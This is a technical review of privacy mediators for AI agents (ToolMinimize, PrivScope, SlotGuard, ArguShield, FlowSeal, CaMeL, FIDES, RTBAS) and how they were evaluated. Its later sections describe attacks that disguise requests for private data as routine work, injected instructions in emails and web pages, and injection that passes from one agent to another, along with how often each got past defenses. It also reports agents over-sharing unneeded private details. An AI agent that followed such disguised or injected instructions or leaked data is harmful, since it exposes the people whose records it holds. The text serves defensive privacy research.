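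Thornton and colleagues' system puts a fixed gate in front of a document store. To open a patient's record, a requester needs both a permitted role and an assignment to that patient. The gate ignores the wording of the request and refuses anything the policy doesn't expressly permit. Thornton and colleagues then tested having language models write the policy by labelling the documents. On 105 invented clinical documents, the models identified the sensitivity level correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but reproduced the list of roles allowed to see a document only 23% to 80% of the time.

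One annotator wrote the correct answers, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed. On 214 cases based on court rulings under HIPAA, the model with the highest overall accuracy (87.8%) permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. The tests used models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which now have successors. A better model might make fewer legal mistakes, but it still couldn't tell from a document whom a clinic has chosen to trust with it.

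The systems in this section get their norms from different places, so they also handle conflicts and silence differently.

| System | Who sets the norm | If sources conflict | If the user has said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMinimize | Tool developers, through the schema; Li and Xu, through their rules | The rules apply, unless the harness passes on the user's consent | It removes private data from optional fields |
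| PrivacyChecker | The model, with an optional guideline | No fixed order | The model decides |
| AudAgent | The model provider's policy, the user's rules, built-in rules | A prohibition overrides a permission | The other rules apply, and data they don't cover counts as a violation |
| GuardianAgentFlow | The user; a model that reads the task and the destination's policy | The stricter decision applies | The model decides |
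| Privacy Conductor | An accountable authority, such as a clinic | The authority settles it in advance | It refuses anything the policy doesn't permit |

Applying the stricter decision is a sensible default because nobody can take back a disclosure, while a user can usually resend a blocked message. However, it means users can tighten the rules but may not be able to loosen them. Someone who wants to tell a colleague about their own illness has the right to, and a mediator that removes the news has also misjudged the flow. Thornton and colleagues count wrongful refusals as norm violations for the same reason. An employer's or a legislature's prohibition should override the user when the data belongs to a patient or a customer. When the data is the user's own, an explicit and informed instruction to share it should normally prevail, but none of these systems clearly guarantees that.

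The destination's policy deserves the least weight because it comes from the party that receives the data. GuardianAgentFlow gives it little weight. When Yang and colleagues replaced protective policies with exploitative ones, the share of unneeded private details the system withheld rose only from 97.5% to 100%, and it still sent all the harmless requests. The model that relied on the full policy sent only 40.5% of the harmless requests.

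Other agents' behavior is also a poor guide to what may be shared. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents become more likely to treat sensitive information as shareable after they see other agents disclose such information. A mediator that infers norms from the surrounding conversation could become more permissive in the same way.

If the user has stated no preference, a mediator can fall back on what most people would want. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained models on human judgments, whereas earlier training had used synthetic lists and the preferences of other models. But *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) stresses that acceptable disclosure varies between users even in the same context. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) makes the same objection to norms drawn from laws or surveys, and adds that users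 may not be able to state their own rules in advance.

A mediator could ask the user instead, but people aren't reliable reviewers. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) cites research in which users with a positive view of AI overlooked harmful leaks in an agent's drafts or accepted them in return for a more detailed message. Asking users a narrow question, such as "Send your diagnosis to this hotel?", would probably work better than asking them to approve a whole draft. It would also help with instructions like "do not send my private details," which even Yang and colleagues' reviewers interpreted differently.

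## How does it reduce a message without breaking the task?

In the weather example, a mediator that can only allow or block the query must either reveal the cancer hospital to the weather service or leave the user without a forecast. The same problem comes up whenever one tool call mixes details the recipient needs with details it doesn't. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a hotel reservation in which the agent sends the booking details together with the phone number, passport number and home address from the user's profile.

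Li and Xu tested a gate that blocked any call carrying health data, financial data or direct identifiers to an outside company. In only 3% of their 60 scenarios did the tools still receive what they needed. When the gate ignored direct identifiers, the figure rose to 37%. Nearly all the scenarios contained highly sensitive data, so blocking would disrupt ordinary use less. Li and Xu label the gate "PrivacyChecker," but the actual PrivacyChecker has the model omit or summarize details in a message, so the result is evidence only against blocking.

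### The operations

ToolMinimize uses the first four operations in the table. The fifth is common in mediators that guard the path to the remote model.

| Operation | Before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | An optional note saying "cardiology appointment at 2pm" | No note | The recipient can't use the detail at all |
| Generalize | A hospital's name and street address | "New York, NY" | Results are less exact |
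| Substitute | The user's email address | "user@example.com" | The recipient can't reach the user |
| Truncate | A nine-digit ZIP code | Its first five digits | Results are less exact |
| Replace and restore | A client's name | A placeholder or an invented name | Local software has to put the real name back correctly |

In the fifth operation, a program on the user's machine records which stand-in replaces which value, so it can restore the real value in the model's answer, or in a tool call just before the harness runs it.

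Some systems also add noise. RECONS, the filter in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, can alter a number slightly where an approximate figure will do. Li and Xu consider noise a poor fit for tool arguments, because formats such as email addresses and dates leave no room for it.

### ToolMinimize: scoring and rewriting a tool call

ToolMinimize classifies the private data in a tool call, scores the call, analyzes the tool's schema and rewrites the arguments. It mostly applies fixed rules to individual fields, whereas GuardianAgentFlow has a model redraft the whole message and check the result.

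The classifier sorts what it finds into ten categories, each with a sensitivity from 1 to 4. Direct identifiers, health and finances get a 4. Locations, family ties and details such as age get a 3, habits and routines get a 2, and vague contextual hints get a 1. ToolMinimize then calculates the privacy cost of the call:

$$PC = \sum_j S_j \times E \times N_j$$

$S_j$ is the sensitivity of item $j$. $E$ is the exposure, which depends on who runs the tool: 0.2 for a tool on the user's device, 0.5 for a remote tool from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-processing contract, and 1.0 for one without. $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does, so only unnecessary data adds to the cost.

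In the weather example, the classifier finds the hospital's name (health, 4), its street address (location, 3) and its ZIP code (location, 3). The weather company has no contract, so $E$ is 1. The tool's schema carries an annotation that a city is enough, so $N$ is 1 for all three items:

$$PC = (4 \times 1 \times 1) + (3 \times 1 \times 1) + (3 \times 1 \times 1) = 10$$

After ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY," only the city is left. The tool needs the city, so $N$ is 0 and the cost falls to 0. Without an annotation, ToolMinimize treats everything in a required field as necessary, so the original query would also have scored 0.

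ToolMinimize uses the schema analysis to choose what to do with each field. It deletes optional fields that contain private data. For required fields, it has rules for common kinds of tools. It reduces weather locations to a city, gives calendar entries a neutral title, and removes identifiers from search queries and facility names from map queries. A general rule covers the remaining tools and handled 62% of the test scenarios. If rewriting fails, ToolMinimize blocks the call by default, though a developer can have it send the original or ask the user.

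Li and Xu chose the weights in the formula by judgment. They tried 110 variations of the weights, and ToolMinimize always had the lowest score among the methods that kept the necessary data. But the score barely correlated with how harmful three language models considered individual calls (0.04 at best), partly because the models rated almost every call as serious. The score is also a simple sum, so it ignores that some details, such as a name and a diagnosis, reveal more together than separately. It is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to measuring harm.

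### How much ToolMinimize removes

For the live test, Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios through GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which produced 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by 81.2% for Llama, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude. Adding the optional GPT-4o check for free text raised the reductions to between 85.1% and 95.6%, but added about 0.8 seconds per call. On schemas from 25 public MCP servers, none of which had annotations, the basic version cut the privacy cost by 79.0%.

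These percentages count only what ToolMinimize detects. An item it misses goes out unchanged and adds nothing to the score before or after rewriting. With pattern matching alone, ToolMinimize found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as Social Security numbers, email addresses and phone numbers, so more than half would go out unchanged even if it handled every detected item perfectly. Adding a named-entity model raised detection to 73.9% and took another 26 milliseconds. The score and the rewriter also use the same annotations to decide what is unnecessary, so a large reduction partly shows that the rewriter follows the rules used to score it.

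Li and Xu report 100% "task validity" in the live test, meaning that every rewritten call fit its schema and kept the fields marked as necessary. A valid call can still be useless, such as a request for directions to a whole city. In a separate test with simulated tools, the rewritten calls gave results equivalent to the originals in 16 of 20 tasks. On 50 PrivacyLens-style scenarios that Li and Xu hadn't tailored to their rules, only 60% of the rewritten calls met the same definition of validity.

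### PrivScope: asking the cloud model for less

PrivScope protects messages sent from the user's device to a cloud model, which ToolMinimize leaves unprotected. Suppose the user needs a dentist, and the local model sends the cloud model a request to find one.

The local model drafts a request that often includes too much detail. PrivScope splits the draft into details and removes the exact values that identify the user or their accounts, including names, phone numbers, insurance member numbers and payment details. It stores these values in a table on the device. The cloud model can find dentists without them, and the local software will need them later to fill in the booking form. Seeam and colleagues call this step local binding.

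The next step tests whether the cloud model needs each remaining detail. The local model considers the details together and judges which omissions would make the search less useful. Fixed rules can then overrule its judgment. A detail from the stored profile or an earlier task stays on the device unless the current request explicitly depends on it, as when the user asks to avoid the dentist they saw last time. A detail that PrivScope can't trace to any source always stays on the device.

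PrivScope then makes the remaining details vaguer. For each type of information it has a ladder of descriptions, from vague to exact:

- region, city, neighborhood, exact address
- month, week, range of days, exact date
- health concern, dental concern, tooth pain

Seeam and colleagues chose the level of detail for each kind of task in advance. They started with the vaguest description and made it more exact until the cloud model's answer was good enough to act on. In use, PrivScope sends just one request, at that level.

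When the list of dentists comes back, the local software sorts it by distance from the user's exact address, checks it against their insurance plan and calendar, and picks one. This works for searches because the cloud model only has to supply candidates. It wouldn't work if the cloud model had to look up a specific record, such as an insurance claim, by its exact identifier, and Seeam and colleagues exclude such tasks.

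In a test of PrivScope on 100 invented requests for medical appointments, 17.7% of the sensitive facts from the user's profile reached the cloud model without protection, and 0.0% did with PrivScope. The table gives further results and compares PrivScope with Presidio, which replaces recognized personal data with labels, and with prompting the local model to rewrite the request discreetly.

| Measure | No protection | Presidio | Rewriting prompt | PrivScope |
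|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values that an attacking model recovered | 64.3% | 29.3% | 39.6% | 23.1% |
| Requests that revealed at least one sensitive fact | 96% | 94% | 97% | 88% |
| Average share of sensitive facts revealed | 81.2% | 58.2% | 63.2% | 56.0% |
| Useful answers from GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| Useful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 63% | 85% | 84% |

PrivScope cut the attacking model's success at inferring the user's private details by almost two-thirds. The attacker saw only the request sent to the cloud and got half credit for partly correct guesses. Yet 88% of outgoing requests still revealed something sensitive, and on average more than half of the sensitive facts were sent in full detail. PrivScope is much better at holding back stored information than at trimming what the user has just typed, which explains both results. Every user request in the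 test contained sensitive facts, such as a symptom or a court appointment, and the search often needed some of them. Of the facts stored on the device that the user hadn't typed, only 0.3% were sent, down from 5.1%.

Usefulness fell by only five percentage points for both models in the table. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly gave general advice instead of naming providers, even when it received the unprotected request. With PrivScope, GPT-4o-mini returned 54% of the providers on its original list and Gemini returned 70%, although some of the change in the lists may be ordinary variation between runs. The extra processing took about three seconds on a laptop. Seeam and colleagues tested only medical booking, so the levels they chose may not suit other kinds of search.

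### Replacing values and restoring them later

Sometimes the remote model has to work with a private item that it doesn't need to know. A coding agent can't ask to open a file, for example, if a mediator has replaced the file's location with the word "PATH." Xia and Park designed SlotGuard for such agents. It changes a path like this:

`/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`

into one like this:

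`REPO_ROOT_1/legal/SENSITIVE_DOC_1.pdf`

The provider no longer learns the names of the user and the company, or that Bob may be about to lose his job. The message still identifies the file as a PDF in a legal folder, and the model can still open it through the harness.

Access keys need a different method. If a mediator replaces a key with the label "API_KEY," the model may treat the key as missing and try to fix the problem. SlotGuard therefore generates a random key with the same format as the real one, so that commands containing it still look normal.

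A stand-in also has to stay the same from one turn to the next, or the model will lose track of what it refers to. For file paths and similar values, SlotGuard computes an identifier with a keyed hash function:

$$u = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{type} \,\|\, \text{value})$$

Here $k$ is a secret key that SlotGuard creates for each session. Within a session, the same value produces the same identifier, but the provider can't compute that identifier without the key. A new session produces new identifiers, so the provider can't match them directly across sessions.

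SlotGuard also records links between a protected value and its fragments or variants, because a log may print an access key in pieces. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 test sessions. None could be reconstructed when SlotGuard used these links, but 23.5% could without them, including all 200 that the test had split up.

When the model proposes a command, SlotGuard checks that each stand-in exists in its table, has the right type and refers to a permitted location. It then inserts the real values so the command can run locally, without adding them to the conversation that goes back to the provider.

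Xia and Park compared this with simpler replacements on 200 tasks. In the table, "typed placeholders" are labels that consist of the kind of value and a code, but don't preserve the shape of a path or key.

| Replacement | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
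| Typed placeholders | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed successfully. The tasks were synthetic and depended heavily on file paths, which probably makes plain labels look weaker than they are, but the gap is very large. A second test, with 160 items from a benchmark of office work, gave a similar ranking. Detection remains a weak point. In a test with 30 file names, SlotGuard's rules recognized only 40% of the sensitive ones. An optional local model found all of them but took about 0.7 seconds per check.

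SurrogateShield applies the same idea to ordinary conversations with an assistant. It replaces a person's name with an invented name, and a Social Security number with another in the right format. It keeps one copy of the conversation with the real values, which the user sees, and another with the invented values, which the provider receives at every turn. A filter that cleaned only the newest message would still send the real values from earlier turns.

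The model may shorten or alter the substitute values, which makes the real ones harder to restore. SurrogateShield first looks for exact matches, starting with the longest. If the substitute name "Ashley Wise" is missing from the answer, it looks for "Ashley" or "Wise" separately, and finally for similar spellings. It doesn't look for parts of a name when the full name is present, because it might put the user's first name into an unrelated mention of "Ashley County."

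*SurrogateShield* tested 1,124 synthetic queries. Queries with invented values in place of the real ones scored 94.9% on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals, compared with 81.6% for queries with labels. The measure doesn't assess the assistant's answers, so the scores are only indirect evidence that the assistant remains useful. In a separate trial, Claude Haiku tried to recover 196 hidden values. It recovered three from the queries with labels and none from those with invented values, a difference too small to show that invented values are safer.

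Dates need more care than names, since a model may have to calculate with them. If a mediator replaced each date in a medical record independently, a patient might leave the hospital before being admitted. Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll (2026), in *Veil-Then-Reveal*, offer a way to move every date in a document by the same secret number of days, $\Delta$. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are two dates written as day numbers, and $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde a_j$ are their replacements, then

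$$\tilde a_j - \tilde a_i = (a_j + \Delta) - (a_i + \Delta) = a_j - a_i$$

If the mediator moves every date in a message $\Delta$ days later, a stay from March 3 to March 10 still lasts seven days. If it also tells the model that today's date is $\Delta$ days later, the model can work out which appointments are in the past.

### Where substitution fails

Substitution suits messages to the remote model because the answer returns through the harness, which can restore the real values. An outside recipient usually acts on the substitute it receives. An airline given the substitute name Ashley Wise would issue the ticket in that name, and a search near an invented address would list pharmacies in the wrong city. If the mediator restores the real value before a tool call, the tool receives it in full, so tool calls still need something like ToolMinimize.

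SurrogateShield makes an exception for local searches. It changes the house number by two to eight and keeps the rest of the address, so a search for nearby pharmacies still returns the right ones, but the provider learns almost exactly where the user is. For topics such as HIV, abortion and domestic violence, it replaces the location completely. This protects the users whom exposure could harm most, but by the paper's own reasoning, it also makes their local searches useless.

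The rest of the text may identify someone even if the mediator replaces every name. *SurrogateShield* gives the example of a user who writes that they are the only radiologist at a particular regional hospital. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) found that after a mediator had processed the text, readers could still infer the underlying facts between 24% and 53% of the time, depending on the setup, down from 100%. Only human reviewers detected these disclosures reliably. A language model acting as judge agreed with the reviewers no more often than chance, so the tests in which models played the attacker call for caution.

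Restoration can also go wrong. According to *PromptGraph* (2026), if the remote model rewrites a placeholder or makes up a new one, its local software leaves the text unchanged, so the user sees a strange code in the answer. A leftover invented name may be worse, because the user is less likely to notice the mistake in a letter addressed to "Ashley Wise" than in one addressed to "PERSON_1".

In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two local models write summaries and reply letters based on documents whose sensitive values had been replaced with placeholders. His software then restored the original values. It restored at least 99% of placeholders correctly in British English but only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian, mainly because Russian names change their endings with grammatical case and the software produced wrong forms.

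He also tested how much existing tools miss. On 1,000 synthetic documents in each language, the best of them left at least one whole private value visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. His own software did so in 0.3% and 0.2%, but he had developed it on earlier documents from the same generator. A tool can only put stand-ins in place of the values it finds, and a long document gives it many chances to miss one.

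### When the task needs the secret

All four failures in Li and Xu's test of 20 tasks were map requests. ToolMinimize had removed an address that the map service needed but no annotation marked as necessary. The GPT-4o check corrects this by treating the starting point and destination as necessary for directions, but the map service then receives both.

Suppose a user needs directions to an addiction clinic. Li and Xu suggest that reducing the destination to a neighborhood is the most a mediator can safely do without asking the user, but directions to the neighborhood wouldn't get the user to the clinic. Sending the street address without the clinic's name does little for privacy, since a map service can easily look up what is at that address.

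A mediator can still protect everything else. The map service doesn't need the user's name or the reason for the visit, and the route could start at a nearby intersection instead of the user's home. PrivScope's division of labor also suggests that the harness could download a map of the whole area and calculate the route on the device, so that the service learns only which part of the city interests the user. This works only if the agent has routing software.

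Otherwise, the user has to decide whether the directions are worth the disclosure. ArguShield allows for this by labeling each value in a tool call "keep," "ask" or "hide." It checks where the value came from, whether the task calls for it and whether this recipient should have it. It sends a value without asking only if all three checks allow it. A value that might help but the user hasn't clearly authorized, such as a home address from the profile, stays on the device until the user approves it.

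Fu and Fu tested ArguShield with four recent models on 120 tasks in travel, shopping and health care. The share of values that were sent without the required permission, or that shouldn't have been sent at all, fell from 84% to 9% on ordinary tasks and from 76% to 6% on tasks with stricter limits. Agents still completed 97% of the tasks, assuming that the user approved every request. A privacy prompt alone reduced leaks at least as much, but the models then completed only 48% to 87% of the tasks.

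ArguShield prompted the user about roughly one value in five, which could become tiresome when an agent makes many calls. Of its remaining errors, 39% were unnecessary questions and 43% were values it withheld for no good reason. The users were simulated, and real users may misunderstand a question or approve a request without thinking. Agents still completed 93% of the tasks when the simulated user refused every request, so few of the tasks can have depended on a value that needed permission. The test is therefore weak evidence about cases like the user on the way to the clinic, who would get no directions after refusing.

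## Can it hold when someone tries to manipulate the agent?

A mediator that lets through whatever a task requires depends on identifying the task correctly. Emily, who wants Mark Evans's diagnosis from Jane's assistant, can exploit this by giving the assistant a task that seems to require the diagnosis, instead of asking for it directly.

### Why a careful prompt isn't enough

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, the September 2026 paper that introduced FlowSeal, starts from the problem that an adversary who writes part of a conversation can influence a model that reads it to decide what to disclose. Stricter instructions don't remove the weakness, because the same model also decides whether the instructions apply.

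The paper's main test case is a consent-checking prompt that other researchers had developed through an automated search in which simulated attackers and defenders improved in turn. Under this prompt, whenever the agent receives a request for information, it must check the sender's identity, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for a reply from the owner's own account. Only 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items leaked to attackers who impersonated the owner or invented excuses.

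But the procedure starts only if the model recognizes a request for information. The paper's three new attacks disguised such requests as ordinary work, so the agent often didn't start the procedure, and it leaked 43.8%, 52.2% and 75.6% of the protected items. Under the same attacks, an earlier, simpler version of the prompt leaked less, 13.3% to 54.7%, and a later, stricter version leaked 39.7% to 69.7%. The search had strengthened the prompt against the attacks it had already covered, but had not improved the model's ability to recognize a request.

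The agents in these tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and one attack was also tested with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may detect more of the disguises. But the argument doesn't depend on exactly how often the disguises work, because an adversary whose first disguise fails can try another.

### How FlowSeal works

FlowSeal moves the final decision to a place that Emily's messages don't reach. It works in four steps:

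1. Before the agent starts, FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. The labels come from the record's origin, so the agent doesn't have to guess what is sensitive.
2. FlowSeal treats all registered records as "tainted," meaning that they may have influenced what the agent writes. When the agent reads an email or document, ordinary code scans it and adds any further records it finds. Text derived from a record inherits the record's label, and a summary of two records needs authorization for both.
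3. The same code, called the interceptor, stops every tool call that would write or share something, whatever the agent believes it is doing. A message to someone the owner has approved goes through. A message to someone on a blacklist doesn't.
4. Most recipients are on neither list. For them, the interceptor gives a separate model the tainted records and the proposed message. This model never sees the conversation, and it answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

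Suppose Jane's assistant mistakes one of Emily's requests for routine work and drafts a text that mentions Mark's diagnosis. It hasn't asked for Mark's consent because it doesn't recognize that it needs to. When it tries to send the text, the interceptor calls the isolated model, which compares the text with Mark's records and returns BLOCKED. The assistant can then write a vaguer text, which the interceptor also checks.

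The agent also receives four extra tools and a short prompt about these rules. The tools let it list the protected records, look up their owners, ask an owner for consent, or get a version of a message with the private parts removed. The paper describes the prompt and tools as a convenience that security doesn't depend on.

### What the theorem covers

The release rule uses three levels of sensitivity. The lowest, $\bot$, belongs to outside destinations, the highest, $\top$, to protected records, and the middle one to the agent's working memory after it has read such a record. Write $\ell(c)$ for the level of a message's content and $\ell(d)$ for the level of its destination. FlowSeal permits the message only if

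$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{declassify}(c,d) = \text{SAFE}$$

The condition on the left requires that the content be no more sensitive than the destination allows. The function $\mathrm{declassify}$ is the isolated model. The paper then proves that no series of actions can send an outside destination anything derived from a protected record, unless $\mathrm{declassify}$ wrongly returns SAFE.

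The guarantee depends mostly on that exception. Once the assistant has read Mark's diagnosis, everything it writes has at least the middle level, while Emily has the lowest. The left-hand condition therefore fails for both a message containing the diagnosis and "See you on Thursday." Only the isolated model can distinguish the two. For messages to outsiders, the theorem guarantees only that FlowSeal leaks no registered record as long as the isolated model makes no mistakes.

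An experiment in the paper confirms that much depends on that model. When the researchers replaced it with an automatic BLOCKED verdict, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored all requests for consent. With an automatic SAFE verdict, leakage under one of the disguised attacks rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

The code still provides a useful guarantee, because it queries the isolated model every time. Comparing a text with a record is also a narrower task than judging whether a conversation is legitimate. Even so, the paper names paraphrase as the checker's main weakness. The theorem also covers only registered records, and in one test FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered.

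### How well FlowSeal did

FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3% of the protected items under the three disguised attacks, and 0% to 3.3% across all eight sets of attacks in the paper's simulations. The highest rate came from 571 conversations adapted from ConVerse, the benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues used for their firewalls. Changing the agent's model made little difference.

The researchers also wrote 105 harmless requests and ran each three times. FlowSeal's agent completed 72.4% of them. Of the five other defenses, the simplest consent prompt completed the most, 75.9%, but it had leaked up to 54.7% under the disguised attacks. The stricter version of that prompt, with the full procedure, completed only 44.7%.

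However, none of these harmless requests called for anything sensitive. A separate test used legitimate requests for private records whose owners would consent if asked, so sharing was the right outcome. FlowSeal's agent shared 32.7% of the items, while agents with the three consent prompts shared 61.0% to 66.6%. It also asked for consent less often, 0.71 times per run compared with about once for the others. Someone who really has Mark's permission would often get nothing, which is a serious drawback in an assistant meant to handle other people's data.

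Another result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its two layers. Removing the prompt and the guidance about the extra tools raised leakage from 0.5% to 8.8%, even though the interceptor still checked every message. Without the guidance, the agent probably attempted more disclosures and the isolated model wrongly approved some of them. If so, the leak rates are low partly because the agent rarely tries to share anything.

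In a live test, the researchers ran one of the disguised attacks on agents with real Gmail and Notion accounts that held invented data. With PrivacyChecker, whose verdict the agent could ignore, 34.7% of the items leaked, while none leaked with FlowSeal. The test counted an item as leaked only if it appeared word for word in the shared page, so it would have missed paraphrases. FlowSeal needed 24 model calls per run, compared with 10 for PrivacyChecker, because agents kept retrying blocked messages, but a run still cost only about five cents.

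### Labels for secrecy and labels for trust

FlowSeal is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which a system labels data, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and restricts where labelled data may go. CaMeL, RTBAS and FIDES, all from 2025, apply the same technique mainly to prompt injection, which FlowSeal does not address.

They need a confidentiality label, which records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label, which records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If a stranger wrote either file, the summary is untrusted.

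FIDES comes from Microsoft. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, it can enforce two policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

Ordinary code compares the labels with these policies just before a tool runs. A simple version of this check would make most agents unusable, because once a model had read one email from a stranger, its context would contain untrusted text and the code would block every later payment or booking.

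FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores the text in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to other tools. If the contents have to be read, a second, "quarantined" model reads them. That model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text can at most make it write a misleading answer.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and put the meeting in the calendar. The planning model has the quarantined model check the emails and return yes or no. The planning model sees only that word, which is too short to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into a variable, and the harness adds them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. The sender can still lie about the date but can't use the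 email to make the agent forward the mailbox.

CaMeL is stricter about planning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and uses them to write a complete program before any outside data arrives. A quarantined model handles that data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can refuse a call, for example one that would email private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step.

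In FIDES, by contrast, the planning model may read the text stored in a variable if it has to. That text then counts as part of the model's context, and the model loses permission for some later actions.

RTBAS addresses overly strict labels differently, according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. It tracks labels as FIDES does, but estimates how they spread through the model, using either the model's internal attention patterns or a second model as judge. The aim is to give a response the labels of only the messages that influenced it, rather than those of everything in the context. This lets the agent do more, but makes the labels uncertain. If an estimate misses a malicious email's influence, the policy check will use the wrong label, even if the check itself works correctly.

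| | CaMeL | RTBAS | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it labels | Every value in the program, by origin and permitted readers | The agent's messages and proposed tool calls, by secrecy and trust | Messages, tool results and arguments, by secrecy and trust |
| What it blocks | Steps that aren't in the original program; calls that break a policy | Calls whose estimated labels break a policy | Consequential actions influenced by untrusted text; data sent to people who may not read it |
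| Why tasks fail | The program can't adapt to what the agent finds | It can only release a field in full or refuse it | Reading untrusted text rules out later actions; the planning model mishandles variables |

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces, with GPT-4o as the model. Without any defense, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES without its policy checks reduced that to 21, because the planning model could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it. With the policy checks on, no attacks succeeded, after the researchers excluded a few cases that were scored incorrectly by the benchmark.

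The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the task completions lost to the policy checks, except in travel, where the policies permit most actions anyway and the variables only confuse the model. Many of the banking failures are unavoidable because those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names or reading untrusted data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead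 of 41%.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons make ordinary agents look more capable than they are. Commercial agents usually ask the user to approve consequential actions, and the comparisons ignore these approvals. Counting only tasks completed without any approval reverses the order. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1% and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

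Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planning model has access to the policies and can take them into account. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini and no limit on approvals, Prudentia and FIDES completed about the same share of tasks (73.2% and 75.7%), but Prudentia needed 19 approvals over the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 37.

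Peters-Gill and colleagues published the most recent results for CaMeL in October 2026, using newer models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models. For the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because CaMeL committed to a program too early. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it discovers it needs one, but CaMeL can do so only if the program allowed for it. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added this to the tool descriptions.

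In security tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the average success rate of the attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. An agent running CaMeL treats a web page as untrusted data, but it may then paste the page's contents into an instruction for a second agent, which trusts the whole instruction, including the attacker's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every system of two or more agents with an untrusted source has this weakness if each agent protects only itself. Their extension of CaMeL sends instructions and data to the next agent separately and refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. It stopped all the attacks but lowered task success on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points.

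The newest models gained little from these defenses. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defense, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested. Xie and Li used attacks that adapted to earlier messages, and reported success rates of 8.1% against CaMeL and 22.5% against RTBAS. They set up both rival systems themselves and don't explain how attacks got past CaMeL.

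### Do these systems protect private data?

Stopping injected instructions removes one cause of leaks, but privacy also depends on the confidentiality labels, which the tests exercised much less. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies because any particular choice would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore show that attackers couldn't add steps to the agent's program, but not that the planned steps sent only what they should.

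FIDES has a confidentiality policy, but by default it labels the user's request trusted and public. The weather query that names a cancer hospital would pass, because the user typed the name and nobody tampered with the agent. Kolluri and colleagues also let a tool send private data to someone not permitted to read it if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues justify such a rule by arguing that a disclosure made in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. The studies of over-sharing contradict this, because their agents disclosed unnecessary details without any outside influence.

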